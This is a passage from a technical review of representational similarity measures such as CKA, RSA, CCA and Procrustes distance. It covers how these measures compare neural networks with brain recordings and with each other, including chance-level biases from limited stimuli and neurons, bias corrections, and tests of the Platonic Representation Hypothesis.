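- They predict brain activity better than simple properties of the stimulus and better than every control, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time.
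- They reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain regions.
- Removing a particular mechanism from the features harms the predictions it should harm.
- The scores come close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 combined comparisons met any of these conditions. Weaker standards would have produced many apparent successes. For example, the model beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 prediction tests, but in each of those 196 a control did at least as well as the model.

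The result supports the use of strict controls more than it counts against language models. Only 35 of the 414 tests had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded responses, so most of the regressions failed to predict the responses. The test for patterns across regions is also hard to pass, even with brain recordings. When Jia used one brain recording as a model of another, the recording passed in a dataset with several sessions from the same people but failed in one that compared different people. Jia limits the conclusion to the data and features analysed.

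### When a hard task should force alignment

Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks. They reason that a hard task has few solutions, so two systems that solve it must be similar in detail as well as overall.

Their first theorem concerns two networks whose unit inputs are related by an affine map at each of two adjacent layers. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the next layer's response where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't create or remove a bend, so both networks must have their bends in the same places, and the units that cause them must match up to scale. This applies only to units the task uses, meaning those whose input crosses zero for some stimuli and on which the next layer depends. If the task can't be solved with fewer than m such units in a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d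 of the first network's units have a match in the second.

The second theorem applies when an affine map relates the last layers of two networks and neither network has redundant units. The preceding layers must then match unit by unit, and so on towards the input, except in a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings.

These theorems would make linear regression and unit matching agree, but their assumptions are strong. The second theorem assumes that an affine map relates the last layers, and the earlier construction with rearranged clusters shows that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee this. Real networks also tend to have redundant units, since some still perform well after compression. Whether brains have few enough redundant units for the theorems to apply is an open question, which Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work.

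Both theorems have versions for approximate agreement, but small errors can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the simulated animals, for example, the inputs to the units were close to linearly related at every layer, yet soft matching predicted the units' responses poorly.

RSA and CKA need a further condition, because they depend on how many copies of each unit a system has. If we replace the lighting unit of system X with nine identical copies, the sums of squares become 9 for the object and 9 for the lighting. X and the new system still predict each other perfectly, but their CKA is only 0.78. An experimenter who happened to record nine lighting neurons for every object neuron would get the same result. Yamins and Nayebi show that RSA and CKA agree with the theory again if such redundancy is removed before the comparison.

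They also predict that among networks that perform well, regression scores should follow behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA scores do. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but their collection included untrained networks, to which the theory doesn't apply.

### What survives a change of measure

*Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compares similarity measures across a collection of models. Yamins and Nayebi report its correlations between measures as 0.73 for ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 for ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of this size mean that two measures give different answers about which of two randomly chosen models is more brain-like about a quarter of the time, and more often when the models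 have similar scores.

Model rankings can also change when models are compared on behaviour instead of neural data. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, found that the correlations between models' neural and behavioural scores were low and sometimes negative.

Broad contrasts depend less on the choice of measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* compared 27 representations, from trained audio models to simple spectral features, using RSA, CKA and Procrustes. All three measures gave a similar overall order and put the trained models on the same side of the spectral features. But much of this agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls, and the measures disagreed substantially when the controls were removed.

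Conclusions about where in the brain a model fits can also hold when the similarity measure changes. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA to map how well models match each part of the cortex while people view scenes. The map correlated at 0.99 with one made using another version of RSA and at 0.91 with one made using CKA. Both alternatives kept the division into two routes. CKA did raise the scores of one object-sensitive region and lower those of early visual areas, so a claim about which single region matches best would be less reliable.

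*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined how the similarity of a network's dimensions to the human brain relates to how consistently other networks share them. The relation was much the same with ridge regression, unpenalized regression and one-to-one matching. These methods range from very flexible to very strict, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two measures as closely related as RSA and CKA.

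## How do the number and choice of stimuli change the scores?

Two unrelated systems usually score above zero because a limited set of responses contains some chance agreement. The more freely a measure can fit one system to the other, the more of this agreement it picks up. With as many units as stimuli, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank pair the same score, but chance agreement distorts scores even when stimuli well outnumber units. A difference between two measures' scores can therefore be an effect of the number of stimuli.

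### How high unrelated systems score

Suppose X and Y each have 50 units, which respond to n = 101 stimuli with independent random noise of equal variance. After centring, each unit's pattern of responses across the stimuli lies in a space of n − 1 = 100 dimensions. If a pattern from Y is scaled to length 1, its squared components along 100 perpendicular directions add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages 1/100. A linear map from X can reproduce only the part of the pattern that lies in the 50 dimensions spanned by X's units, which is 50/100 of its variance on average.

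This explains the chance level p/(n − 1), which favoured wide layers in the layer-matching test. For a regression scored on the stimuli it was fitted to, p is the number of units in the predictor. The mean squared canonical correlation averages the same share over the whitened directions of the smaller system, so p is the number of units in the larger one. Both chance levels are 0.5 here.

The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY. This matrix has 2,500 entries, each with an expected square of 100, so the numerator is about 250,000. The denominator is the geometric mean of the same sum for XᵀX and for YᵀY. In XᵀX, the chance covariances between different units also contribute about 250,000. The 50 diagonal entries are the units' sums of squares, about 100 each, and add another 50 × 100² = 500,000. The total for YᵀY is the same, so CKA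 is about 250,000/750,000, or one third. For two systems with p units each and n stimuli, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n − 1), which approaches 1 as the ratio of units to stimuli grows.

The Procrustes cosine adds the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds their squares, so many small chance covariances raise the Procrustes cosine more. When the number of stimuli, n, is much larger than the number of units, p, its chance level is about 0.85√(p/n). This follows from an error bound that Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues derive for a worst case in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023). The table gives approximate chance levels for two systems of 50 units.

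| Measure | 101 stimuli | 1,001 stimuli | 5,001 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, scored on the fitted stimuli | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA, uncorrected | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

With 101 stimuli, two systems that share no signals score 0.50 with CCA and 0.33 with CKA. An analyst might wrongly conclude from these scores that the systems share signals but give them different variances.

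Real units have unequal variances, which lowers chance CKA but not chance CCA. The CKA calculation uses the participation ratio in place of the number of units. If both systems have 50 units but a participation ratio of 5, chance CKA falls to 5/105, or about 0.05, while chance CCA stays at 0.50.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two convolutional networks with fMRI responses to 720 photographs and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854. Uncorrected CKA rose from layer to layer. Shuffling the brain data, so that its rows no longer matched the photographs shown to the networks, lowered CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Shuffling leaves the number of units and their variances unchanged, so most of the apparent agreement depended on those. With a corrected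 version of CKA, the shuffled data scored zero. The matched fMRI data had a small positive score, but the matched MEG data did not.

### What each correction fixes

Scoring a regression on held-out stimuli prevents overfitting from inflating the score. The same is true of CCA if we fit the directions on one set of stimuli and compute the correlations on another. With few stimuli, though, the fitted map is poor even when the systems are related, so the held-out score is too low.

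CKA has no fitted map to test. Its chance score comes from the diagonal entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which compare each stimulus with itself and are positive whatever the systems represent. In the example with 101 stimuli, they contribute about 99% of the numerator. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match, so the expected numerator for unrelated systems is zero. Individual scores can then be slightly negative.

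Murphy and colleagues took the zero score for random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that this is true only when the real similarity is zero. When an experimenter records a sample of Q neurons from each of two larger populations, debiased CKA is on average the true value multiplied by about

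1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. For two populations with identical geometry, a participation ratio of 101 and 50 recorded neurons each, the result is one third instead of 1. Uncorrected CKA gave the same value to two systems that had nothing in common.

Here the error comes from the denominator, which pairs each neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues leave out those pairs too. They tested the correction on recordings from areas V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each. Two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of one animal should score about 1. The corrected estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older estimates were far too low. Between the two animals, corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Convolutional networks also matched IT less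 well than V1, but the monkeys' scores fell by a similar factor, so the networks came about equally close to the animal-to-animal level in all three areas.

The correction assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the area, which is doubtful for an electrode array that covers one patch of cortex. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) report in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that recording few neurons also lowers CCA scores, and they propose a denoising method to estimate the similarity of the full populations.

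Procrustes distance is harder to correct. The fitted rotation adapts to chance covariances in the sample, so the distance comes out too small. Pospisil and colleagues prove that the worst-case error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes four times as many stimuli. Sums of even powers of the singular values, such as the sum of squares in CKA's numerator, have unbiased estimates. Procrustes distance depends on the sum of the singular values themselves, which the corrected estimator that Pospisil and colleagues propose approximates by a weighted combination of the even powers. Using more terms reduces the bias but makes the estimate more variable.

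In recordings from mouse visual cortex, this estimator correctly gave about zero for unrelated responses, where the usual estimate was too high. But for two groups of 40 neurons from the same recording, the confidence interval for the cosine covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 with 400 images, and still ran from about 0.25 to 0.75 with all 2,800.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or of squared Procrustes distance can be completely free of bias. The centred kernel distance, which compares the two tables of inner products without CKA's normalisation, does have an unbiased estimator for its square. If D² is the true squared distance, and M stimuli and N₁ and N₂ neurons are sampled at random, the estimator's variance is at most

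C(D²ε + ε²), with ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The dimension of the stimulus space doesn't appear in the rate, so natural images need not require more samples than simple patterns. According to the formula, extra stimuli eventually stop helping unless more neurons are recorded too. With 100 stimuli and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.03. Using 10,000 stimuli with the same number of neurons reduces it only to 0.02, but using 200 stimuli and 200 neurons per system reduces it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording about as many neurons as stimuli.

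Trial-to-trial noise that is independent across neurons does not bias this estimator, even with one presentation per stimulus. If the noise is correlated, two presentations per stimulus are enough to avoid bias. However, the distance is not invariant to scaling, so it changes when we multiply one system's activations by a constant.

A permutation baseline works for any measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this procedure:

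1. Shuffle the order of the stimuli in one system and recompute the score.
2. Repeat this a few hundred times and find a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Replace the observed score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.33. If the analyst compares many pairs of layers and reports the highest score, the shuffled analysis must also use the highest score, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, scoring each speech model by its best layer accounted for 46% of the models' margin over single-layer baselines.

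The shuffle baseline defines what a score of zero means but doesn't correct other errors. For example, two identical populations that score one third because the experimenter recorded too few neurons will still score far below 1. The test assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable, so stimuli that come in groups, such as frames from the same film, need a shuffle that preserves the groups.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

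In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' size and ability. But larger models have more units and layers, and both raise the scores even of unrelated systems.

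Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2026 with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. The number of units ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of stimuli. If the variance were spread evenly, chance CKA would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range, but variance in real networks is more concentrated, so their chance levels are lower. They correlated each measure's similarity scores with the language models' ability, before and after correcting the scores with the permutation baseline.

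| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

SVCCA also lost its trend, but mutual nearest neighbours and two related measures based on neighbours kept it. For each stimulus, mutual nearest neighbours finds the ten closest stimuli in each system and computes the share that the two systems have in common. Its chance level is 10/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on the number of units. As with Jaccard similarity in the ReSi benchmark, invariance to rotations can't explain why these measures behaved differently from CKA, because CKA is also invariant to rotations.

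The trend in CKA weakened but did not vanish, since a correlation of 0.45 remained. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no agreement after correction, so even these distances don't seem to converge.

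*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each system, which is the set of n − 1 connections that joins all n stimuli with the smallest total length, and computes the share of connections that the two trees have in common. For the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with ability after correction, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968.

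They then gave a shared connection full weight only if its length also matched in the two systems. At a strict setting, where a 1% difference in length cuts a connection's weight to 37%, the tree score fell to about 5.5% of its earlier value and the neighbour score to 5.8%. Some loss is inevitable with a stricter measure, so it is more informative that both scores also rose less steeply with ability as the requirement became stricter.

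You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between stimuli at every scale but much less on distances. The evidence for convergence at the global scale is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a minimum spanning tree, which always connects each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's connections are therefore local, which helps to explain why the global and local scores agree so closely.

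The number of stimuli also changes what a neighbour-based score tests. Among 1,000 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog may be other animals, but among a million they are probably very similar dogs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models drops as the dataset grows and the number of neighbours stays fixed. The models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but they agree less on the order within a category. The relation between agreement and ability also doesn't extend to recent language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share as the full set of criteria under which they agree, with a relation and tolerance stated for each, instead of asking whether they have converged.

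### Which stimuli to include

All these measures have invariances that apply to the columns of the activation matrix, which represent units. Choosing different stimuli changes the rows, so it can change the scores even when a measure is invariant to mixing or rescaling the units. In the four-photograph example, CKA between X and Y is 0.35. Leaving out the car by night raises it to 0.55. If we show only photographs taken by day, the lighting signal disappears, X and Y differ only in scale, and CKA is 1.

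*A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, published in October 2026, measures how much this matters for speech models. Each row of its activation matrices represents one vowel category, averaged over many recordings. Phoneticians can describe vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which gives a table of distances between vowels that doesn't depend on any model. The study uses RSA to score each representation against this table. Its main effect is the gap in scores between pretrained speech models and simple spectral features, which is 0.0545 in English.

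Two analysts who each picked five of the 28 English vowel categories at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the effect. Using all 28 categories instead of five changed the average gap by only 0.005. When the random sets were restricted to those as spread out as the vowels of real languages, to avoid implausible choices, the difference between analysts was still about twice the effect.

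The scores also depend on how the stimuli are grouped. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average but those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so the margin of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. The rules for discarding recordings also affected the margins. In Polish, the spectral features were ahead by 0.047 when the analysis included all vowels, and by 0.002 when it excluded those shorter than 100 milliseconds.

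The rankings of the representations were more stable than the gaps between their scores. The rankings of the 27 representations on two random sets of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.93. With sets of five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 when only trained models and spectral features were included. Even minor choices substantially changed the rankings of languages by how well the models represent them.

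The results on vowel selection come only from English, the one language in the sample with enough categories for the test. In most comparisons of image networks, each row is a single image, so the problem of grouping doesn't arise. The choice of images can still change the scores, though scores from a few thousand photographs will usually be more robust than scores from five vowels. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* recommends listing the categories in full and varying the inclusion rule, because no simple summary of a set predicted its effect on the scores.

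### Stimuli with symmetries

Even a well-chosen set of stimuli can make two equally good codes look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates this with four neurons that encode an angle. Their preferred angles are φ, φ + 90, φ + 180 and φ + 270 degrees, where the offset φ can be any angle. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the difference between its preferred angle and the stimulus angle, or with zero if the cosine is negative.

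The offset doesn't affect how well a linear readout can recover the angle, but it changes the similarities between responses. For stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inner product between the responses to adjacent stimuli is sin φ cos φ. With no offset, each stimulus activates one neuron and the inner product is zero. With an offset of 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons and the inner product is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82.

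Adding the same offset to every preferred angle is equivalent to rotating the stimuli, but not to rotating the activation space. A larger invariance class wouldn't solve the problem, because the offset moves the angles at which the neurons' responses bend, and no linear map can move those angles.

The effect soon becomes negligible as more neurons of the same breadth are added. The similarity between two stimuli can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.1 with eight. However, training can leave a larger network with only a few distinct neurons, because several become identical or a penalty on activity silences most of them.

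Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated versions of a handwritten character. The networks ended up with different offsets, and CKA between two networks was lower when their offsets were further apart (correlation −0.91). But a network's offset had no clear relation to how accurately it reconstructed the images.

The codes are equivalent only for tasks in which every angle matters equally. If upright characters matter more than tilted ones, the offset may affect performance, and a measure that detects it is useful. The similarity tables of pretrained image classifiers also changed with the starting angle of a rotated image, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't claim that those representations are functionally equivalent. To ignore such a symmetry, a measure would have to allow a transformation of the stimuli as well as the units, and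 the analyst would have to know the symmetry in advance.
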